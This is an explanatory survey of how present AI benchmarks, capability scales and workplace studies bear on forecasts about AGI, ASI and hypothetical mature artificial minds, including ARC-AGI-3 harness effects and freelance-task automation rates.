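# Reasoning from Present AI Systems to Mature Artificial Minds

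## What a mature artificial mind would be, and what must be inferred

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work for which people use their minds, such as reading, calculating, planning and making discoveries. Its most capable systems at any given time are called frontier models. At present these are large neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text and other data. One example is Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Researchers can test a frontier model, observe it at work, or train a smaller version and see what changes.

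A mature artificial mind is a hypothetical general AI whose abilities are near the limit that physics, mathematics and fully developed technology allow. Nobody has built or designed one, so every belief about such a mind must be inferred from today's AI systems, brains, the history of other technologies, or theory. The word "mind" here refers to what a system can do and leaves open whether it has any experience of its own.

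### Four points on one scale

People often confuse two milestones that lie between frontier models and a mature mind. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks.

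Any definition of ASI based on human performance must specify which tools the humans have, because people with better tools perform better. In the extreme case, a group of people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues therefore limit the humans to the technology of 2010. By their definition, an ASI reliably outperforms tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem with that technology, and it needs perhaps a tenth of the time.

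The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "technological maturity" for an end state of technical progress. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) defines it as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what would give life meaning once people had reached it. By analogy, a mature artificial mind is one whose capabilities are close to the feasible maximum for a mind. Because this standard refers to what is possible, while the definitions of AGI and ASI refer to people, nobody can say how far above ASI a mature mind would be. The feasible maximum might be only a little above the best that a whole research field of humans can do, or so far above it that the step from AGI to ASI would look small.

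Universal AI, a mathematical ideal of a learner and decision-maker, lies beyond the end of the scale. No computer can run it, so even a mature mind could only approximate it.

It follows almost directly that the first AGI would not be a mature mind. Genewein and colleagues expect it to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, since present models already are, but such a system can still be far from the limit of what is possible. The first ASI would probably not be a mature mind either. Bostrom and colleagues say superintelligence would speed progress toward technological maturity, and they think early versions may quickly build more advanced ones. Both claims imply that the early versions fall short of the limit.

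Forecasts become unclear when people confuse these terms. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a Scientific American article of September 2026, quotes the Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas as observing that many people now say AGI when they mean ASI. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions that support his observation, including one that reserves the term for AI that performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. Agüera y Arcas himself, by contrast, holds that the language models of 2023 were already AGI. A forecast that gives AGI a date may therefore refer to a machine already in use, a rough equal of the median human, or something more capable than every living person, and in none of these cases does it forecast a mature mind.

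Bostrom and colleagues cite surveys from the 2010s in which machine-learning researchers gave separate estimates for human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence. The researchers thought the first was more likely than not by 2050 or 2060, and gave a 75% chance that the second would follow within another 30 years. A reader who confuses the two milestones overlooks the possibility that decades separate them.

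### Breadth and depth

An older distinction separates narrow AI systems, which do one job, from general ones, which could take on any task. It suited chess programs but fits frontier models badly. A single model can translate a contract, debug a program and explain a proof, so it is hardly narrow. Yet it can fail at tasks that people find no harder than the ones it does well. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness, and it makes "general" misleading too, because the word suggests that a system is about equally competent at everything.

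The old contrast uses one word for two properties. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates them into performance, or depth, which is how well a system does a given task compared with people, and generality, or breadth, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. A pocket calculator, in an example from Musser, is superhuman and narrow, whereas the first large language models were general and barely articulate. The two properties form the axes of a grid. Its examples date from September 2023 and are now outdated, but they show how the scheme works.

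| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals of 2023 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays Go | None |
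| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None (this cell is ASI) |

To reach a level in the general column, a system must meet that level's standard on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI may still be Expert or even Superhuman at some. "Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, so for English essays, only people who are literate and fluent in English count.

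Some of the disagreement over the word AGI is about which level of the grid it refers to. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas's usage at Emerging. They place OpenAI's, which requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, at Virtuoso. Genewein and colleagues use AGI to mean the Competent level. Their ASI is stronger than the ASI at the bottom of the table, which has to outperform every individual but not a large organisation.

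Morris and colleagues did not supply a test with their scheme. They left open which tasks to include, what share of them a system must pass, and whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, are required. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework with making generality an explicit axis, but says it underspecifies how percentiles translate into levels and has no fixed procedure for revising the levels. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the framework and proposes basing measurement on a taxonomy of human cognition, arguing that existing efforts miss part of the range of human cognition and lack sound comparisons with people.

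Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree and give it six grades, from G.0 (no task in any domain) to G.5 (every human cognitive task). AlphaGo, which masters a single game, gets G.1. A Waymo self-driving car, which handles a family of related tasks, gets G.2. G.3 covers several domains that call on different cognitive abilities, and G.4 covers most human cognitive domains. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later and stronger model equipped with tools, at G.3, although they rate Claude higher on autonomy and on the complexity of the goals it can pursue. So a model can improve a good deal without moving up in generality, at least on a scale this coarse.

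Both scales reach their top level before the mature mind. A system slightly better than the best human at everything and a system at the limit of the possible would share Level 5 and grade G.5, because both scales are defined by human tasks and human performance. Morris and colleagues observe that an ASI might do things no human can, such as communicating with animals, but performance on such tasks cannot be ranked as a percentile of skilled adults.

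### Three inferences

Arguing from a test result to a conclusion about a mature mind requires three separate inferences, any of which can fail even if the others hold.

**From a score to an ability.** A learner who passes her driving test has shown that she can drive on the roads near the test centre, in daylight, with an examiner in the next seat. This is usually good evidence that she can drive elsewhere, because people who manage the test roads tend to manage other roads too. For an AI system, we need separate evidence that a test score reflects a broader ability, since abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. A score can also overstate how well a system works for its users. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts needed to get its best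 results.

**Extrapolating beyond the observed range.** Between the ages of five and ten, a child grows about six centimetres a year. Extending that line to age forty predicts a height of over three metres. The measurements are accurate and the line fits them, but the prediction is wrong because it assumes that the process behind the growth will continue unchanged.

**From today's designs to designs that nobody has invented.** Anyone who reasons from language models to a mature mind is in much the same position as an experienced petrol-car mechanic who is asked about a vehicle that nobody has yet invented. Some of her knowledge may apply, but she can't tell which parts. If she were asked about an electric car, she could look at one and see that her knowledge of tyres and suspension carries over, while her knowledge of spark plugs and oil changes does not.

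A claim about a mature mind that rests on test scores needs all three inferences, and each adds uncertainty. Many other claims about AI need fewer. For example, a forecast that next year's model, built much like this year's, will score higher on the same test requires only extrapolation beyond the observed range.

### Uncertain claims and speculative ones

Interpolation means estimating a value between measured values, and extrapolation means estimating one beyond them. A child's height at seven and a half can be safely estimated from measurements at seven and eight, almost regardless of the true pattern of growth. An estimate beyond the last measurement depends on which curve one chooses, and several curves may fit the measurements equally well.

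Growth processes show how bad this can get. Take a quantity that will level off at a ceiling $L$ along the S-shaped logistic curve

$$y(t) = \frac{L}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}},$$

where $r$ is the growth rate and $t_0$ the moment at which the quantity reaches half its ceiling. Long before $t_0$ this is almost exactly $L e^{r(t-t_0)}$, a pure exponential. When the quantity stands at one per cent of the ceiling, the two curves differ by about one per cent, which ordinary measurement error would hide. At $t_0$ the exponential is twice as high as the logistic, and after that it keeps climbing while the logistic flattens. Genewein and colleagues note that frictions typically bend runaway growth into an S, but where AI has begun to automate AI research they call the point at which this sets in unknown.

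Even a forecast that uses the right curve will go wrong if its growth rate is slightly off. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of ten billion in a decade. If the true rate were fivefold, the factor would be about ten million, a thousand times smaller.

All this makes a claim uncertain, but not necessarily speculative, which is worse. A claim is speculative when nobody has past cases against which to check the method, so the margin of error is itself a guess. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain is uncertain about tomorrow, but she has thousands of earlier forecasts and can measure her reliability by checking whether it rained on about 70% of such days. Someone who gives a 70% chance that mature minds will have a certain ability has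 no such record to check.

By that standard, much of the path even to ASI is speculative. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes to it from AGI: scaling up present methods, finding new ones, combining many AIs into groups, and recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. They think scaling is the only route with past data to which anyone could fit a forecast, and they call forecasts that reach beyond a change of paradigm "quite vacuous". A speculative claim may still be true and worth planning for. Bostrom and colleagues call machine superintelligence a speculative prospect, but assume its arrival in order to work out what would follow for policy. They don't claim to have shown that it is likely.

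### From below and from above

Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to reduce uncertainty about ASI, and both also apply to mature minds. One starts with today's systems and trends and extrapolates up. The other starts with what theory rules out and works down. No signal in a machine can travel faster than light, no program can solve certain well-defined problems, and the theory of universal AI limits how well any agent can learn from a given amount of data, averaged over all the environments a computer could simulate.

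The approach from below starts from measured facts, but it needs all three inferences to reach a mature mind, and Genewein and colleagues warn that ASI may turn out very different from the extrapolation. The approach from above needs none of these inferences and no test results, because a limit that holds for every possible machine also holds for machines nobody has thought of. For example, the claim that no mature mind will send a message faster than light is about as safe as a claim about an unobserved system can be.

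The known limits are loose, and Genewein and colleagues concede that these limits do not easily settle whether an ASI could do something as concrete as curing ageing. They compare the theory of universal AI to thermodynamics, which does not immediately yield a design for a modern engine.

If AGI comes soon, it may well resemble present models, and current trends would then be a better guide to it than theoretical limits. Those limits apply more directly to a mature mind than to less capable systems, because a mature mind is by definition close to a ceiling. But that ceiling is what fully developed technology could achieve, and nobody knows how far it lies below the limits that theorists can prove.

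## Tests that compare present systems with human abilities

Psychologists have tested human abilities for more than a century, and some AI researchers now use their methods on machines. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult (a higher standard than the median human) in both the range of its abilities and its skill at each.

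To decide which abilities count, Hendrycks and colleagues use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together. The theory places general intelligence at the top, a handful of broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each 10% of the total score.

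Each domain is divided into narrower abilities that are marked separately. On-the-spot reasoning is worth 10 marks: 2 for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe), 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation (inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback alone). GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 7, with half marks for induction, none for adaptation and full marks for the rest.

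| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Problems that habit cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
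| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of 100** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 marks higher than GPT-4, and a third of that gain came from seeing and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 could not do at all. So part of the rise reflects new kinds of input and output rather than better thinking.

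The scheme specifies tasks but not tests, so anyone can grade a model with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the questions, but two graders may arrive at different totals. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project page. The 57% was by then the score of a year-old model, and they had published no score for any model released in 2026.

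### How to combine the domains

GPT-5's ten marks have an arithmetic mean of 5.7 out of 10. Their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is zero because one of the marks is zero. The choice between these two standard averages therefore determines whether GPT-5 is rated more than halfway to AGI or at the bottom of the scale.

The choice depends on whether strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Adding up marks assumes that it can. Hendrycks and colleagues add up marks, but they also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, which fits poorly with that method. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. In their example, a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia.

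Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing a single average by using a whole family of them. Let $s_i$ be the score in domain $i$ as a fraction of full marks, and $n$ the number of domains. The generalised mean is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

At $p=1$ this is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at $p=-1$ it is the harmonic mean, and as $p$ falls without limit it approaches the lowest score of all. The lower $p$ is, the less a strong domain can make up for a weak one. Fourati's final score averages $M_p$ over the range from $-1$ to 1:

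$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p\,dp.$$

| Score in % | $p=1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0$ | $p=-0.5$ | $p=-1$ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The 58 is one point above the sum of the published domain scores. The 16 is a geometric mean, which would normally be zero because some domain scores are zero. Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth to keep the formula from breaking down; using one billionth would have given 8 instead of 16. The AUC is less sensitive to this choice and would be about 22% with no such floor.

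The geometric mean is very sensitive to scores near zero. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 1%, the arithmetic mean of its scores would rise from 57% to 57.1%, but the geometric mean would rise from 0 to 39%. Such a small improvement in memory is unlikely to make such a large difference to general intelligence.

Strict averages also depend on how finely one divides the abilities. When Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean within the domains too, GPT-5's reasoning score drops from 70% to 19%. Its hearing score drops from 60% to almost nothing, partly because it scored zero for rhythm and musical judgement. A deaf mathematician would also score zero for auditory processing, and therefore zero overall, which is an absurd measure of her general intelligence.

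Fourati points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, and that these results are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support for the lower figure, because the percentages measure different things and a comparison with mathematics, where GPT-5 earned full marks, would have favoured the higher one.

### Uneven between tasks that look alike

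Jaggedness also appears within domains. A model may answer one question correctly and fail a slightly reworded version. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares a model's knowledge to a bridge on pylons. The pylons are points where the model has the correct answer. Between them it has to interpolate, and the risk of error grows with the distance between pylons.

Suppose a bridge's spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8$ metres. A benchmark that counts each span once therefore makes the bridge look safer to cross than it is.

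Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The bridge is safer, but the walker still spends 80% of her time on the longer spans. If scaling up a model works like this, it raises ability without reducing the unevenness. A system far more capable than today's could then still be jagged, and this would stop mattering only when even its largest gaps in ability were small.

Gans offers a theoretical model and does not measure any real system. Gans also assumes that extra knowledge shortens every span in the same proportion. Developers could make the bridge more even by finding the longest spans and building pylons there, and Gans treats regular spacing as a separate way to improve an AI model.

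### One ability or several

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single factor, general intelligence or *g*, explains this pattern. In people, one factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in test scores.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looks for the same pattern in machines by treating 39 language models as the test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests. Not every model has a score on every benchmark, so the central analysis uses 19 models and five benchmarks. Krakauer standardises each benchmark to a variance of 1, for a total of 5, and finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. This sum captures 4.5 of the 5, or 90%.

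Progress over time could explain much of this, since later models are better than early ones at almost everything. But the general factor still explains 77% after Krakauer subtracts the trend over time. Shared training data may account for some of what remains after that adjustment, because most models learn from overlapping collections of text.

The "fall" in the title comes from splitting the models by period, this time with four benchmarks. The general factor explains 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among models from the next six months, and 64% among later models, from the period when companies began to release models trained to reason at length. But Krakauer concedes that the last group, with only four models, is too small to confirm a second factor. When all the models are pooled in a single sample, with new ones added as they are released, the share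 never drops below 90%. Test ceilings may explain part of the fall, since models that all score close to full marks have nearly the same scores.

A dominant general factor is compatible with a profile that runs from 0 to 10, because the factor describes differences between models and the profile describes one model. If every model scores zero for long-term memory, memory contributes nothing to the differences between them and so doesn't affect the factor. Krakauer's five benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, and none of them tests long-term memory. A high general score is good evidence that a model will do well on similar tests, but it provides little evidence about an ability that all the models lack.

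### Whether human categories fit machines

Psychologists derived their categories of ability from people, and machines' abilities may group differently. In Krakauer's data, with the general factor removed, scores on school arithmetic problems correlate with scores on short programming tasks, while scores on competition mathematics correlate with scores on graduate-level science questions. Hendrycks and colleagues would put both kinds of mathematics in one domain. Nineteen models are too few to establish new categories, but the result is a reason to doubt that "mathematical ability" is a single ability in a language model.

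A test may also measure one ability in people and another in machines. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes a visual IQ test on which top models score 15 to 40 points higher when they receive the puzzles as text. It also reports that models did much worse on some grid puzzles after an engineer enlarged them without changing the logic, though a person would barely notice the difference. The models' errors probably came at least partly from trouble perceiving the puzzles rather than from poor reasoning.

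Google DeepMind's framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* is also based on human cognition, but its list of abilities is different. It has eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds problem solving and social cognition, which each combine several of these. It leaves out speed, which counts for a tenth of the marks in the other scheme, because speed depends partly on hardware and networks.

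In DeepMind's protocol, evaluators first give a system a broad set of private tasks, and an independent party checks the tasks and the results. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper-secondary education then does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the evaluators work out what percentage of these adults the system outperforms in each faculty. The published profiles are of hypothetical systems, and DeepMind acknowledges large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

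The framework also concedes much of the objection about categories, accepting that some parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines and that machines will have abilities with no human counterpart. Language models, for instance, take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it. The framework's defence is that it measures what a system can accomplish, regardless of how the system does it. A system that can't plan will probably struggle with long tasks, whether or not planning in machines resembles planning in people. The framework acknowledges that researchers still have to show how weakness in each faculty affects real work.

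Human categories are adequate for finding tasks that people can do and machines can't. But Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, like Morris and colleagues' levels, stops too low to measure a mature mind, which would score the same 100% as a highly proficient adult.

### Learning something new

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a rival idea in 2019. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) explains his view that a benchmark score shows skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data. He sees intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Someone who learns chess in a week would show more intelligence than a program that needed millions of games to reach the same standard.

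Chollet built the ARC-AGI tests around this idea. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic notions such as objects, counting and simple geometry. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, uses rules that combine several steps.

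Reports on these tests often give human performance as 100%, which can mislead. According to Vahdati and colleagues, panels of people can solve every puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, but the average participant solved 60%. A machine that scores 80% therefore does worse than a panel but better than the average participant.

The problem that Chollet identified still partly affects the tests. The winners of a 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 used hundreds of thousands of artificial practice examples to reach 24%. Bigger commercial models did far better, but Vahdati and colleagues could not tell whether this came from better reasoning or from training on similar material.

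ARC-AGI-3 replaces puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, discover the goal, work out how the game behaves and plan how to win. The score depends partly on how many actions the player needs, as a measure of how much experience it takes to learn the game.

In February 2026, Vahdati and colleagues noted that the best scores fell from above 90% on ARC-AGI-1 to 13% on a preview of ARC-AGI-3. They took such drops between versions as a sign of fundamental limitations. Buntz (2026) reports that every frontier system scored below 1% when the full test came out in March. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, and nearly 100% with a custom adapter (*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The earlier low scores showed the limits of the systems tested, but were poor evidence about later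 systems.

### The model or its harness

Astra's two scores come from the same test run with different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects the model to the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, explains that the Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses the record when it gets long.

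| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At low effort, changing the harness raised Astra's score from 17.5% to 98.0%, a larger gain than any change in effort produced. In the adapter runs at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. This comparison doesn't count what Astra learned in training or what the players learned growing up.

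There is a good case for crediting the model with the higher score, because the adapter contains no hints about the games and gives Astra back only its own earlier thinking. If a chess player forgot everything after each move except what she had written on a card, her results would reflect her memory loss more than her skill at chess.

ARC Prize nevertheless has reasons to report the lower figure too. A common harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. Deciding what to write down is also a mental skill, and Astra did much worse when it had to rely on that skill. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the 99.9% figure and calls the test saturated. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are more closed and predictable than the real world.

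DeepMind's framework recommends testing the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people will use. It accepts that the same model then counts as more or less intelligent depending on the software around it, which is awkward because we don't usually say that a person becomes cleverer by picking up a calculator. At the very least, it argues, the people in the comparison should have the same tools. For a mature artificial mind, only the whole system would matter. But anyone using a series of test scores to extrapolate towards such a mind needs to know whether the model improved, the surrounding software improved, or both, because the two may not keep improving at the same rate.

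### Memory that lasts

GPT-5 scored zero in only one domain, long-term memory storage, which many researchers regard as the main ability still missing. Test tasks include, for example, naming somebody the system met yesterday or giving the gist of a film from last weekend. *Continual Learning*, a 2025 blog essay, describes a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week. Language models of this kind learn during training, and developers then freeze the weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned.

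Developers work around this mainly by putting a lot of material into the context window, the text that a model can process at once, or by letting the model search a store of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". A long context window serves as memory for a few hours, but they argue that it becomes expensive and unreliable when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. They also argue that looking things up in a database is no substitute for learning from experience.

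Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of the other gaps, including those in vision, hearing and false recall. For lasting memory, they think researchers need a breakthrough, but only one about as large as the step to the first reasoning models in 2024. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who suggested that a model might update its weights while in use and said that many ideas close to existing ones could work. This is an informed guess, since nobody had yet completed the research.

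Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results from September 2026 show that better workarounds can help enormously. Preserving its reasoning and condensing its record let Astra keep its place through long games. But ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether a system remembers what it learned a week earlier, so the results do not show whether Astra would improve on GPT-5's score of zero.

The two measurement schemes also disagree on what would count as an improvement. Suppose a system wrote excellent notes after every conversation and consulted them before the next. DeepMind's framework measures how well a system keeps track of information over time, by whatever mechanism, so good enough notes could earn a high mark. Hendrycks and colleagues would suspect another contortion. One way to settle this would be to have the system practice a skill that is hard to put into notes, such as judging when a particular client is unhappy,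 and see whether it improves over several months.

A mature artificial mind would not share this weakness. People learn throughout their lives, so lasting learning is physically possible, and a mind near the limit of what is possible would have it. The same reasoning applies to every other domain in which present models fall short of people. Because a mature mind would keep learning, a frozen model is a doubtful guide to it, even where the model does well. A single round of tests can describe the frozen model's abilities, which stay much the same from week to week, but the abilities of a mind that kept learning would depend on what had happened to it since the last test.

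## What present systems do in real work

Test-makers prefer tasks that are easy to mark, but much of the work employers pay for is hard to mark. Real jobs often come with vague instructions, awkward file formats and a customer who may reject the result. Watching AI systems do these jobs is therefore the most direct way to test whether their scores reflect real ability.

### Paid freelance projects

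The Remote Labor Index is a collection of 240 projects that human professionals completed, from floor plans and ring designs to animated adverts and video games. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) built it for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. They bought most of the projects from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, and each includes the brief, the input files and the finished product. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

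An AI agent, a model that can operate a computer over many steps, gets the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The scores below come from Mazeika and colleagues, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and a later Scale Labs leaderboard from October 2026. The project counts are calculated from the percentages.

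| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |

The top two models are one project apart. Scale Labs gives no margin of error, but with 240 projects, chance could move a score of 21% by about five points either way. The rise since launch is far too large to be explained by chance.

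Some of the rise is due to the harness. At launch, each agent could spend $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a much more generous set-up for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, with up to 24 hours per project, more than thirty professional applications, and a second agent that criticises the work until it approves the result or the budget runs out. The model still mattered a good deal. Fable 5 did nearly twice as well as Opus 4.8 in this set-up, although it had three times the budget because it costs more to run.

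On the same Scale Labs leaderboard, Opus 5 scores 99.4% on a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, but such models are far from able to do most computer work. Many of the freelance projects require an agent to look at or listen to its own work and notice mistakes. At launch, agents delivered eight-second videos instead of eight-minute ones, and houses that changed shape between views. Later failures are harder to spot. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that was supposed to show its 3D model, but the picture came from an image generator and the model was a malformed lump.

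An AI judge can easily pass work that people would reject. The Center for AI Safety built one and tuned it until it matched human verdicts on older models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed only 6.3%. It ranked the models almost correctly but greatly overestimated the improvement.

On these projects, agents don't fail more often on jobs that take people longer, although measuring a model by its time horizon rests on the idea that they would. They still fail at transcribing music, which is quick for a skilled professional, but finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. Performance may improve more evenly on text-only work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI performance on more than 6,000 text tasks, and found broad, continuous improvement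 with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. But it included only tasks that a language model could at least attempt, which excludes much of what makes the freelance projects hard.

Even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would not mean that AI could replace freelancers, because Mazeika and colleagues left out tutoring, project management and other work that involves dealing with a client or a team. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks in this and two similar benchmarks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could do whole jobs. They still expect scores to rise as AI becomes more useful in practice, which seems reasonable.

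### Software

Programmers leave much better records of their work than illustrators do. They usually submit it as a pull request, a set of changes that colleagues can review before they are merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used these records to follow 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

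In the tenth month, the average active developer made 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 a month, or 2.09 times as many. Output might have risen for other reasons too, so He and colleagues compared each developer with her own earlier record and with coworkers in the same month. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods, which average over the whole period since each developer took up AI, give gains of only 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically secure. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They may be right, but nobody assigned the tools at random, and the size of the effect remains uncertain.

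The developers don't seem to have inflated the company's count of pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. However, longer pull requests are weak evidence of more work, because coding agents tend to write wordy code.

The company was also about as favourable a place for AI as one could find, with no limit on developers' spending on the tools. Even there, the gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, which matters because much of the world's important software is old.

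In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched each person who started using an AI tool with someone similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared the two about five to seven months later. Autocomplete tools suggest code as the developer types, supervised agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents complete a task alone.

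| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured |

Together, the three kinds of tool raise commits by about 180%. The headline figure for releases is an increase of about 30%, but it excludes autonomous agents, so the two are not quite comparable. Without those agents, commits rise by about 145%, still nearly five times the increase in releases.

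Enthusiasm explains some of the rise in commits, since people tend to take up a new tool when they are about to work hard. Developers who adopted Docker, a popular non-AI tool, were still making 23% more commits months later. The percentage increases are also largest for developers who had been doing little. Among the most active quarter, supervised agents raised commits by 62%.

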